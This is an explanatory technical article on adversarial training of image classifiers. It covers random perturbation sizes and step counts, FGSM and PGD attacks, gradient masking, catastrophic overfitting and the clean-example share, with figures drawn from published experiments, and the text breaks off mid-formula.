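# Adversarial training with random perturbation sizes and step counts, and robustness to attacks stronger than those in training

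## What is randomised in training, and what makes an attack stronger

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, harder to fool. During training, an attack program slightly alters the images to make the model misclassify them, and the model learns the correct labels of the altered images. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples, and the change is often too small for a person to see.

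The perturbation size ε (epsilon) is the largest change that an attack may make. For images, it usually limits how far any one pixel may move, given either in levels on the 0–255 scale of pixel values or as a fraction such as 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training uses one value of ε and one number of attack steps throughout. A randomised schedule draws ε, the step count or both from a distribution for each image or batch, and often leaves some images unaltered, or clean. The model's robustness to attacks stronger than any in its training depends on those draws and on whether the attack is stronger because it allows a larger perturbation, searches more thoroughly or is designed with fuller knowledge of the defence.

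### FGSM and PGD

Both of the standard attacks rely on the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the image. The loss is a number that is low when the model gives the right label with confidence, and the gradient shows, pixel by pixel, which way a small change would raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

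x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a 0–1 pixel scale caused an error rate of 89.4% in one neural network and 17.9% in another of the same kind that had trained on equal parts clean and FGSM images.

As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained the network on images with random noise, adding or subtracting ε at each pixel, and FGSM still caused errors on 86.2% of images. Random noise has, on average, no component along any particular direction, so it rarely comes near the direction that causes errors. Randomised schedules therefore use the gradient to set the attack's direction, and randomise the maximum perturbation size and the number of steps.

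Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with k smaller ones of size α. It recomputes the gradient at each step and pulls back to the edge any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ]

The symbol Π stands for projection, which pulls the image back into the allowed range. An early form of the attack, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), starts from the clean image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the allowed range. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. They also found that FGSM comes close to PGD when ε is small, because the loss is then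 nearly linear over the allowed range. When ε is larger, a single gradient predicts changes in the loss less accurately.

### Fixed and randomised objectives

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over θ: E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E₍x,y₎ is the average over images and labels, δ is the perturbation, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation within ε, and the outer minimum chooses weights that keep that loss low on average. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with k steps of PGD and then updates the weights on the image PGD returns. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of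 size 2. Similar values are still used, and *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) gives ε = 8/255, step size α = 2/255 and ten steps as common settings.

A randomised schedule with clean images has a different objective:

minimise over θ: E₍x,y₎ [ c · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − c) · E₍ε,k₎ L(θ, A(x; ε, k), y) ]

A(x; ε, k) is the image the attack returns for a drawn size ε and step count k, and c is the clean share, the fraction of the loss that comes from unaltered images. Goodfellow and colleagues used c = 0.5 with a fixed ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) drew ε separately for each training image in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, an early large-scale use of the idea. Equal weighting is still used, for instance in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a small PGD study by Durgule (2026).

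Training with random sizes replaces the single maximum in the fixed-size formula with an average over sizes. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 16, so a network with a low worst-case loss at 16 also has a low worst-case loss at every smaller size. If the training attack found the maximum, drawing ε between 0 and 16 would add no requirement beyond those of training at a fixed 16. It would only shift weight toward the smaller, easier sizes. Any further benefit must arise because real attacks miss the maximum, or because networks can fail to learn at all when every training image carries the largest perturbation.

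### Why a random step count is also a random size

The draws of ε and k interact. From a clean starting image, k steps of size α can move a pixel by at most kα, and the projection stops it at ε, so the largest change is

min(ε, kα)

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, an attack can reach 2/255 after one step, 4/255 after two and 6/255 after three, and it needs at least four steps to reach the full 8/255. Drawing the number of steps k at random under these settings therefore also varies the perturbation size, even though ε is fixed.

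When both ε and k vary, the mixture contains more small perturbations than large ones. If ε is uniform between 0 and 16 levels, k is uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and α = 2, the step count limits how far a pixel can move in 35% of draws. An attack can then move a pixel by 6.25 levels on average, although the mean of ε is 8. The reduction is greatest at the top of the range, where ε exceeds 12 in a quarter of draws but only a tenth of the attacks can move a pixel more than 12 levels.

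A random start loosens the limit on distance from the clean image but doesn't remove its effect. The start may already lie at the edge of the allowed range, so the distance can reach ε after any number of steps. But much of that distance is noise. If the gradient's sign stays constant, two steps of size 2 from a uniformly random start within ε = 8 put a pixel on average 3.5 levels from its clean value in the harmful direction, slightly less than the 4 levels from a clean start.

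Trainers can keep the number of steps k from limiting the size of the perturbation by tying either k or the step size α to the bound ε. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* sets k to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. With a step size of one pixel level, this gives ten steps at ε = 8 and twenty at ε = 16, enough to reach the bound. Durgule sets α to a quarter of ε, so four steps are enough at any ε. Without such a rule, an experiment that varies k cannot separate the effect of a longer search from the effect of a larger perturbation.

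### A linear classifier, worked through

A linear classifier with two classes shows what averaging over ε does, because FGSM is exact there: no other perturbation within ε is worse. The model scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels. Call the score in favour of the correct class the margin m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the loss becomes

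log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

The effect adds up over pixels, so tiny changes to each one can have a large total effect. Goodfellow and colleagues report that FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised such a classifier's error from 1.6% to 99% when telling 3s from 7s.

For an image with margin m = 4 and ‖w‖₁ = 0.5 per pixel level, an attack at ε = 8 reduces the margin to 0, and one at ε = 16 reduces it to −4, so the image is misclassified. The last column of the table gives the slope of the loss with respect to ‖w‖₁ with m held constant, which measures how strongly training pushes the weights down.

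| Perturbation size in training | Mean loss | Slope in ‖w‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ε = 8 | 0.69 | 4.0 |
| Uniform on 0–16 | 1.20 | 5.6 |
| Fixed, ε = 16 | 4.02 | 15.7 |

The uniform schedule has the same mean size as fixed ε = 8 but a higher loss, because the loss curve bends upward as ε grows. Draws above 8 supply about 92% of the total. Small draws soon stop contributing, because the loss on an image is close to zero once it has a comfortable margin at that size. The schedule's effect on the weights is still much closer to that of fixed ε = 8 than to that of fixed ε = 16, since the largest sizes are drawn only occasionally. Making half the images clean halves this effect from 5.6 to 2.8, which is less than that of fixed ε = 8 without any clean images. A random step count under a fixed α also makes large perturbations rarer, which weakens the draws that supply most of the loss.

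Small and large draws of ε can also push the model's weights in opposite directions. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task with one feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many weak features, each with a mean of η in the direction of the label. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy on clean data. An attack of size ε shifts their mean to η − ε, so their average still indicates the correct label when ε is below η but indicates the wrong one when ε is above it. At ε = 2η, a classifier that relies on this average is right less than 1% of the time, and Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under attack. If training draws ε from a range that extends both below and above η, weight on the weak features lowers the loss for some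 draws and raises it for others. The weight the model learns to give them then depends on the distribution of ε and the share of clean examples.

A linear classifier's margin falls linearly as ε grows, so its behaviour up to ε = 16 determines its behaviour at ε = 24. The same cannot be assumed of neural networks, because they are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) split trained networks into the pieces on which they are exactly linear and found that a clean image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different pieces. The networks were also less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

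For such a network, the randomised objective includes only losses on images within the largest drawn ε of a training image. Two networks that agree on all of those images have the same objective value, however much they differ one level further out. Because networks' outputs tend to change smoothly, some resistance may carry over to larger perturbations, but the objective does not guarantee it. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale and found that its accuracy dropped sharply when the attack's ε was just above that value.

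Networks can also be vulnerable to perturbations within the training range if the training attack is weak. Networks trained on one-step FGSM attacks sometimes undergo catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the collapse happens almost within a single epoch. Afterwards, FGSM perturbations smaller than the training size do more damage than full-size ones, whereas larger perturbations normally do more damage. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes this state as a distorted decision boundary, with the full-size perturbation on the correct side and a smaller one in the same direction on the wrong side.

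*Make Some Noise* (2022) multiplied each one-step perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1, and this alone prevented catastrophic overfitting at every ε in its tests on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. This is good evidence that random sizes close gaps in robustness below the training maximum for one-step attacks, but it is not evidence about sizes above the maximum.

### Larger, more thorough or better informed

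Researchers measure robustness as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack. They report it next to clean accuracy, the share it classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy can fall for three reasons.

An attack with a **larger perturbation** may move pixels further than any attack in training did. Testing for this takes a series of attacks with ε rising past the training maximum, each with enough steps to reach the limit ε sets. Seven steps of size 2 from a clean image can move a pixel only 14 levels, so they do not properly test ε = 16. Accuracy should keep falling to zero as ε grows. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its full range can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier can label. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for judging defences on the whole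 curve of accuracy against perturbation size, and uses an ensemble of attacks to evaluate 30 defences this way under four measures of size.

**An attacker can search more thoroughly at the same ε** by taking more steps, restarting from several random points or using a better algorithm. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and, at ε = 8, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. On MNIST, increasing the attack from 40 steps to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, and using 20 restarts of 40 steps each lowered it to 90.4%.

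Step count is a poor measure of how thorough an attack is, though. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD with a fixed step size stops improving after a few iterations, often well short of the highest loss. The usual cross-entropy loss can stop the attack from making any progress, because the gradient rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic when a model is extremely confident. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy under a strong PGD variant using cross-entropy, but only 41.16% at the same ε when the variant used a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores.

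Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the user and has become a standard test:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress slows, each time resuming from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on the scale-free loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
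- Square Attack, a random search of 5,000 queries that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components, and for all but one they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Plain adversarial training held up fairly well. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but do not claim that it finds every adversarial example. *Generalist++* (2025) still describes it as widely regarded as the most reliable attack.

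**Knowledge of the whole defence.** The attacker may have no access to the model, know part of the defence, or know all of it. The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues isolate this factor because the same seven-step attack at ε = 8 was run with gradients from three different networks. Robust accuracy was 86.0% with gradients from a copy trained only on clean images, 64.2% with those from an independent copy given the same adversarial training, and 50.0% with those from the network under attack.

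For a single classifier, full knowledge means access to its weights. A defence with other parts, such as a purifier (a network that tries to remove adversarial changes from the input before classification), is tested with an adaptive white-box attack, which is computed with full knowledge of every part. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains how to mount one. If the preprocessing step is smooth, the attacker takes gradients through it and the classifier together. If it has no usable gradient but roughly preserves the image, the attacker runs it normally in the forward pass and computes the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. If it is random, the attacker averages gradients over many runs. A randomised training schedule does not in itself require that averaging, because the random draws end with training and the finished network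 is deterministic.

### Gradient masking

All three kinds of test can overstate robustness if the defence relies on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A different search method can still find those examples within ε. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, at the ε that each paper had claimed to withstand. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on it.

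They list several warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the model beat attacks with full access.
- Random sampling within ε finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger ε does not raise the attack's success rate.
- Success stays below 100% even when ε is unlimited.

A network after catastrophic overfitting shows the fourth sign, since full-size FGSM perturbations harm it less than small ones do. A flat curve of accuracy against ε is therefore ambiguous. The network may resist larger perturbations, or the attack may have stopped working, and only testing with a different kind of attack at the same sizes can show which. The problem also affects a newer defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted that defence's loss around an image and found a surface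 so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to get across it. Much of the spikiness disappeared once the evaluators switched off the model's randomness.

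## Random perturbation sizes on ImageNet, 2016

Kurakin and colleagues drew perturbation sizes at random because the networks they trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that ε. They recommended a separate draw for each training image and tried this with Google's Inception v3 classifier on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier work on adversarial training had used much smaller datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. The trained network resisted a one-step attack at every perturbation size they tested, but had almost no resistance to an attack that took many small steps within the same limits.

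### The evidence for a random draw

Kurakin and colleagues make the claim about fixed ε in one sentence and give no figures to support it. None of the paper's eight tables or its graphs compares a network trained at a fixed ε with one trained at random sizes. The tables vary the attack, the activation function, the number of adversarial images in each batch and the network on which the attacker computes the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues also say that one distribution of sizes gave the best results, but they don't report results for the others. The paper therefore shows how a network trained with random sizes performs, but not how much the randomness contributes.

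If a network trained at a fixed ε = 16 is still vulnerable at ε = 8, adversarial examples remain within the training range and the training attack is failing to find them.

Later experiments showed such gaps in networks trained at a fixed size. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, took images that a CIFAR-10 network classified correctly both without an attack and under FGSM at ε = 8/255. They scaled each FGSM perturbation to 100 sizes, up to the full one, and measured the share of images for which a smaller perturbation caused an error. In a network trained with a one-step attack, this share rose in epoch 22, as accuracy under seven-step PGD collapsed. It fell back between epochs 45 and 72, when robustness temporarily returned. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, the most damaging FGSM perturbations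 after such a collapse were about 20% of the training size, or 1.6/255 for a network trained at 8/255.

These experiments make the 2016 observation credible for sizes below the training value. They say nothing about sizes above it.

### The training recipe

Kurakin and colleagues trained on 50 machines in parallel. Each machine repeated the following steps:

1. Take a batch of 32 clean images.
2. Draw a value of ε for each of 16 images, and compute an adversarial version of each with the network's current weights.
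3. Replace those 16 images with their adversarial versions, leaving the other 16 clean.
4. Update the weights on the mixed batch.

The network used batch normalisation, which rescales its internal values using statistics from the whole batch, and Kurakin and colleagues considered it important for each batch to contain both clean and adversarial images. Training on fully adversarial batches also worked, but accuracy on clean images was slightly lower. After comparing several proportions, they made half of each batch adversarial. Training ran for about 150,000 updates, the first 10,000 on clean images only. Introducing adversarial images later than that lowered accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4 percentage points.

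The training attack was a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL))

y_LL is the least likely class. The minus sign makes the step reduce the loss for that class, whereas FGSM increases the loss for the true class, so the attack doesn't need the true label. Training on random noise instead did not improve robustness to FGSM at ε = 16. A network trained on images with ε added or subtracted at random scored 32.7%, compared with 36.7% for a network without adversarial training.

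The program drew ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, rejected values further than 16 from zero, and dropped the sign. Small sizes were therefore more common than under a uniform draw.

| Range of ε | Share of draws in the 2016 recipe | Share under a uniform draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 40% | 25% |
| 4–8 | 31% | 25% |
| 8–12 | 19% | 25% |
| 12–16 | 9% | 25% |

The mean ε is about 5.8 levels, and about 28% of draws exceed 8. An average batch contains four or five images with ε above 8, including one or two above 12.

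The loss gives adversarial images a lower weight as well. With m images in the batch, n of them adversarial, and a weight λ on each adversarial image, it is

Loss = [ Σ_clean L(θ, x, y) + λ · Σ_adv L(θ, x′, y) ] / [ (m − n) + λn ]

Kurakin and colleagues set m = 32, n = 16 and λ = 0.3. Adversarial images therefore make up half the batch but only 4.8/20.8, or about 23%, of the total weight in the loss. Images with ε above 8 account for less than 7% of the weight, and those with ε above 12 for only about 2%.

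Large perturbations can still have influence out of proportion to their weight if the network has a higher loss on them. In the linear example of the previous section, draws above 8 supplied most of the loss. They probably did not for Inception v3 by the end of training, because its accuracy under the training attack was then almost the same at every size.

### Accuracy under one-step and iterative attacks

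Kurakin and colleagues tested the network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose top-ranked label is correct. Both iterative attacks change each pixel by one level per step. One moves the image towards the least likely class, as the training attack does, and the other moves it away from the true class.

| Test attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
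|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Standard | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Standard | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, true class | Standard | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
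| Iterative, true class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy by 44.4 percentage points under the one-step attack and by 0.8 points under its iterative version. The two attacks have the same target class and the same limit on each pixel, and differ only in that the iterative attack takes 20 steps at ε = 16 and recomputes the gradient at each. With a limit of 2 levels (ε = 2), the iterative attack takes only two or three steps, yet it lowered accuracy far more than the one-step attack did at ε = 16.

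Every perturbation size in the table lies within the training range of 0 to 16, so the network failed because the attack searched better, not because the perturbations were larger. The paper has no results above 16, and the nearly flat one-step results give no reason to expect robustness at larger sizes. Accuracy was slightly higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 2, although a larger perturbation should make an attack stronger. The network without adversarial training was also slightly more accurate at 16 than at 8, which suggests that a single large step can overshoot the region where the image is misclassified.

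The adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the standard one against the iterative attack on the true class at every perturbation size. At ε = 16, this attack left the standard network with 25.9% accuracy, while the iterative attack towards the least likely class left it with 0.7%. Someone who tested only the weaker attack would have greatly overestimated the robustness of both networks.

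Kurakin and colleagues tried several changes to the network:

- **More layers.** A deeper version kept 74.4% accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 16 and lost less clean accuracy.
- **More width.** Networks of twice the normal size came close to their clean accuracy under one-step attacks, but none did so under iterative attacks.
- **A different activation function.** One alternative raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack from 30.2% to 47.0% at ε = 2, but only from 1.6% to 2.4% at ε = 16. It also cost about two points of clean accuracy.

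They also tried training on iterative adversarial examples. This took a lot of computation, significantly reduced accuracy on clean images and did not make the model more robust. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

### Label leaking

One reason for choosing the least-likely-class attack was that FGSM produced implausibly good results. A network trained and tested with FGSM correctly classified 76.6% of clean images, but 86.2% of adversarial images at ε = 2 and 88.7% at ε = 8. A network trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack correctly classified 77.3% of clean images and 73.4% of adversarial images at ε = 8.

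Kurakin and colleagues named the effect label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label in a single, predictable step, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels contains information about that label. A network can learn to classify the image from this pattern. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it.

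Label leaking disappeared in their experiments with attacks that do not use the true label, and also with iterative attacks, presumably because those produce more varied perturbations. They also re-examined the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it leaked 79 labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. Nobody had noticed this because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented.

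Removing the true label does not by itself make FGSM a good training attack. Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on a version of FGSM that uses the network's predicted label instead. Under ordinary FGSM at ε = 2, this network's accuracy was 43.2%, only slightly better than the 40.7% of a network without adversarial training.

Training with random perturbation sizes does not always stop a network from classifying attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay repeated the ImageNet recipe on CIFAR-10 in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017). They kept the same distribution of sizes and the same adversarial weight, and made half of each batch adversarial. They trained a 110-layer network using only least-likely-class perturbations for the adversarial half. It classified 92.3% of clean images correctly and 95.2%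 of FGSM images at ε = 16. Under an iterative version of FGSM, its accuracy was 59.4% at ε = 2 and 9.2% at ε = 4.

Na and colleagues attribute the high FGSM accuracy to the shape of the loss. In a smaller network trained the same way, they found that the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM counterpart had a slightly negative average correlation for ε between about 1 and 3. FGSM takes its direction from the gradient at the clean image, so where the correlation is negative, moving further in that direction reduces the loss and can return the image to the correct class. This explanation does not require the training images to contain the true label. It also fits a result in the 2016 paper, where a network trained on least-likely-class perturbations scored 72.9% under FGSM at ε = 2 and 76.2% at ε = 8.

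*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) disputes the choice of the least-likely-class attack for training. It reports that FGSM did more damage than the least-likely-class and random-class attacks, both to a normally trained network and to networks trained on each of the three attacks. It therefore uses FGSM in training. But this ranking of one-step attacks does not show which of them, when used in training, would make a network robust to iterative attacks.

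### Why one-step training masks gradients

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the failure to the training objective. One-step training minimises the average loss on the image that the attack returns:

minimise over θ: E₍x,y₎ [ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ]

The image x_FGSM depends on the weights θ, because the attack uses the network's own gradient. Training can therefore reduce the loss by changing how the network classifies perturbed images or by making the attack produce weaker ones. This gives two very different kinds of solution:

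- In a robust network, no perturbation within ε causes a high loss: L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0.
- In a network with masked gradients, the attack misses perturbations that do cause one: L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max L(θ, x + δ, y).

In the second case, the loss surface curves sharply close to the clean image, so the gradient is accurate only over a very short distance, and a full step in its direction produces an image that does not fool the model. The training loss is low in both cases, so the objective does not favor the robust solution.

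Tramèr and colleagues tested the Inception v3 network from the 2016 experiment for this kind of masking. On 1,000 images, they compared the loss from the one-step attack with the loss from an iterative attack, which stood in for the unknown maximum. The one-step loss averaged 19% of the iterative loss for a standard Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The directions of the two attacks also agreed less in the adversarially trained network, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13. Its gradients were longer on average than the standard network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), but they poorly predicted how the loss changed further from the image.

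Adversarial training made Inception v3 more resistant to one-step perturbations, and it also weakened the perturbations computed on that network. Those computed on the standard Inception v3 caused a 39.2% error rate in Inception v4, another undefended network, while those computed on the adversarially trained version caused 31.1%.

Tramèr and colleagues exposed the weakness with a small change to the attack. They first moved every pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, then computed one gradient at the new point and used it for the remaining ε/2. At about ε = 16, this lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2%, even though the perturbation stayed within the range of sizes used in training. An attack with two gradient steps left accuracy at 41.7%, so a random first step worked better than following the gradient at the clean image.

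Drawing ε at random does little to prevent this kind of masking. For a given image and set of weights, all the perturbations the one-step attack can produce lie on one straight line from the clean image. Training at random sizes reduces the loss along that line but does not directly constrain it elsewhere. The 2016 network's accuracy was nearly constant from 2 to 16 levels along the line, but an iterative attack found adversarial examples off the line within 2 levels of the clean image.

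The 2016 recipe used random perturbation sizes but still produced a network vulnerable to iterative attacks. This complicates the conclusion of Kim and colleagues that the problem with one-step training is the perturbation's fixed size, not its direction. Random scaling also prevented catastrophic overfitting in *Make Some Noise*. The 2016 recipe failed on CIFAR-10 too, in experiments by Na and colleagues, so the dataset alone cannot explain the difference. The recipe also gave adversarial images a small share of the loss and targeted the least likely class, and either choice could have mattered.

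Because of the masking, Kurakin and colleagues also underestimated attackers without access to the network. They had found that iterative attacks rarely transfer. At ε = 16, only about 13–15% of the successful iterative least-likely-class examples made on one standard Inception v3 also fooled another, compared with 56–58% for FGSM. They concluded that a network vulnerable only to iterative attacks would have some indirect protection against such attackers. But the adversarially trained network was more vulnerable to one-step attacks from other networks than to the one computed from its own gradient. Its error rate was 36.3% on perturbations from Inception v4, compared with 26.6% on its own. The worst of a larger set of transferred attacks raised it to 40.8%.

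As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training perturbations from other networks whose weights stayed fixed. The network in training cannot weaken those perturbations by distorting its own gradients. With three such networks, the worst error under transferred attacks fell to 33.4%, while the clean error rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. But iterative and random-start attacks with full access to the trained network worked about as well as before.

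### What multi-step training changed

Multi-step training makes masking harder because the attack recomputes the gradient after leaving the clean image. A sharp curve in the loss near the image may spoil the first step, but later steps can correct it. The CIFAR-10 version of the 2016 recipe had 9.2% accuracy under an iterative attack at ε = 4, while the network Mądry and colleagues trained with seven-step attacks had 45.8% at ε = 8. The networks and attacks differ, but the multi-step network was more accurate even though it was tested with larger perturbations and more steps.

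Mądry and colleagues used a fixed ε and no clean images, so this improvement did not require random sizes. Kim and colleagues found no gaps at smaller sizes in the multi-step networks they examined. Their measure of those gaps stayed at zero throughout training, even with only two PGD steps of ε/2 each. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) used 50-step PGD from ten random starts to track robustness during training. Robustness collapsed at around epoch 30 with FGSM training and around epoch 180 with a faster one-step variant, but remained stable with seven-step PGD training. Kurakin and colleagues' reason for randomising ε therefore seems to apply mainly to one-step training.

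Iterative perturbations can also help when they come from another network. Na and colleagues added some to training from a network that had already been adversarially trained, which raised accuracy under the iterative attack at ε = 4 from 9.2% to 33.4%. Accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 fell from 95.2% to 66.7%. At least part of that drop was probably because the original figure was inflated, since it was higher than the accuracy on clean images.

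The main drawback of multi-step training is the computation it requires, because each step needs another gradient. Researchers therefore returned to one-step attacks, now with a random start. An early attempt by Tramèr and colleagues on MNIST had failed. Their network had over 90% accuracy under the random-start attack used in training but 18.0% under twenty-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* found that FGSM training collapsed above ε = 5/255, while a version with a uniformly random start worked up to 8/255.

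Leaving out the projection after the step extended the range to 11/255 and raised accuracy at 8/255 from 43.57% to 47.56% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Without projection, the start and a step of size ε together change a pixel by an amount uniformly distributed between 0 and 2ε in the direction of the step, with a mean of ε. Projection reduces any change above ε to ε, which lowers the mean to 0.75ε. The modification therefore introduces random perturbation sizes for individual pixels, half of them above the nominal limit.

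Increasing ε for the whole image is less reliable with one-step training than with multi-step training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* reports that training on multi-step attacks with a larger ε improves robustness to some extent. Training with plain FGSM or its random-start version did not benefit from the larger ε, because both led to catastrophic overfitting.

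## How many clean examples to keep in training

Including clean images in adversarial training helps a network stay accurate on ordinary inputs. In a randomised schedule, the share of clean images is effectively the probability of drawing ε = 0. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean images half the weight in the loss, while Mądry and colleagues left them out. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) compared the two choices on ImageNet. Leaving clean images out raised robust accuracy by 18.3 percentage points under a very long attack, but lowered it slightly under a short one.

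Networks lose clean accuracy when they train only on adversarial images. This happens even though training at a large ε should in principle protect clean accuracy too, because the unaltered image is one of the inputs an attacker may choose.

The clean share c also determines how much robustness training will give up for clean accuracy. Since the clean loss counts for c of the total and the adversarial loss for 1 − c, a change in the network that lowers the clean loss by 1 reduces the total as long as it raises the adversarial loss by less than

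c / (1 − c)

When clean and adversarial examples have equal weight, this limit is 1. In the 2016 ImageNet recipe, clean images had about 77% of the weight, so the limit was 3.3.

### Batch composition in the 2016 experiment

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 with between 0 and 32 adversarial images in a batch of 32 before settling on half of each batch. They trained and tested with the one-step attack towards the least likely class. The second column of the table assumes that they kept their usual weight of 0.3 on each adversarial image.

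| Adversarial images in the batch | Share of the loss | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 31.5% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 73.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.9% | 75.8% |

Four adversarial images per batch were enough to raise accuracy at ε = 16 by 36 points without lowering clean accuracy. Increasing the number from 16 to 32 added only 0.4 points at ε = 16 and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, so making half of each batch adversarial looked like a sensible compromise.

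Robustness to large perturbations required more adversarial images per batch than robustness to small ones. With four per batch, accuracy was about 2 points below its best value at ε = 2, but 10 points below it at ε = 16. The distribution of perturbation sizes in training probably explains part of this difference. Only 9% of draws exceeded 12 levels, so about one in three batches with four adversarial images contained a perturbation that large.

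But a one-step test cannot show whether a different clean share would have helped against the iterative attack, which the half-and-half network barely resisted.

### What batch normalisation does to a mixed batch

An image network computes many channels, each of which responds to a particular pattern in the image. For each channel, a batch-normalisation layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the whole training batch and replaces every value v with

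a · (v − μ) / σ + b

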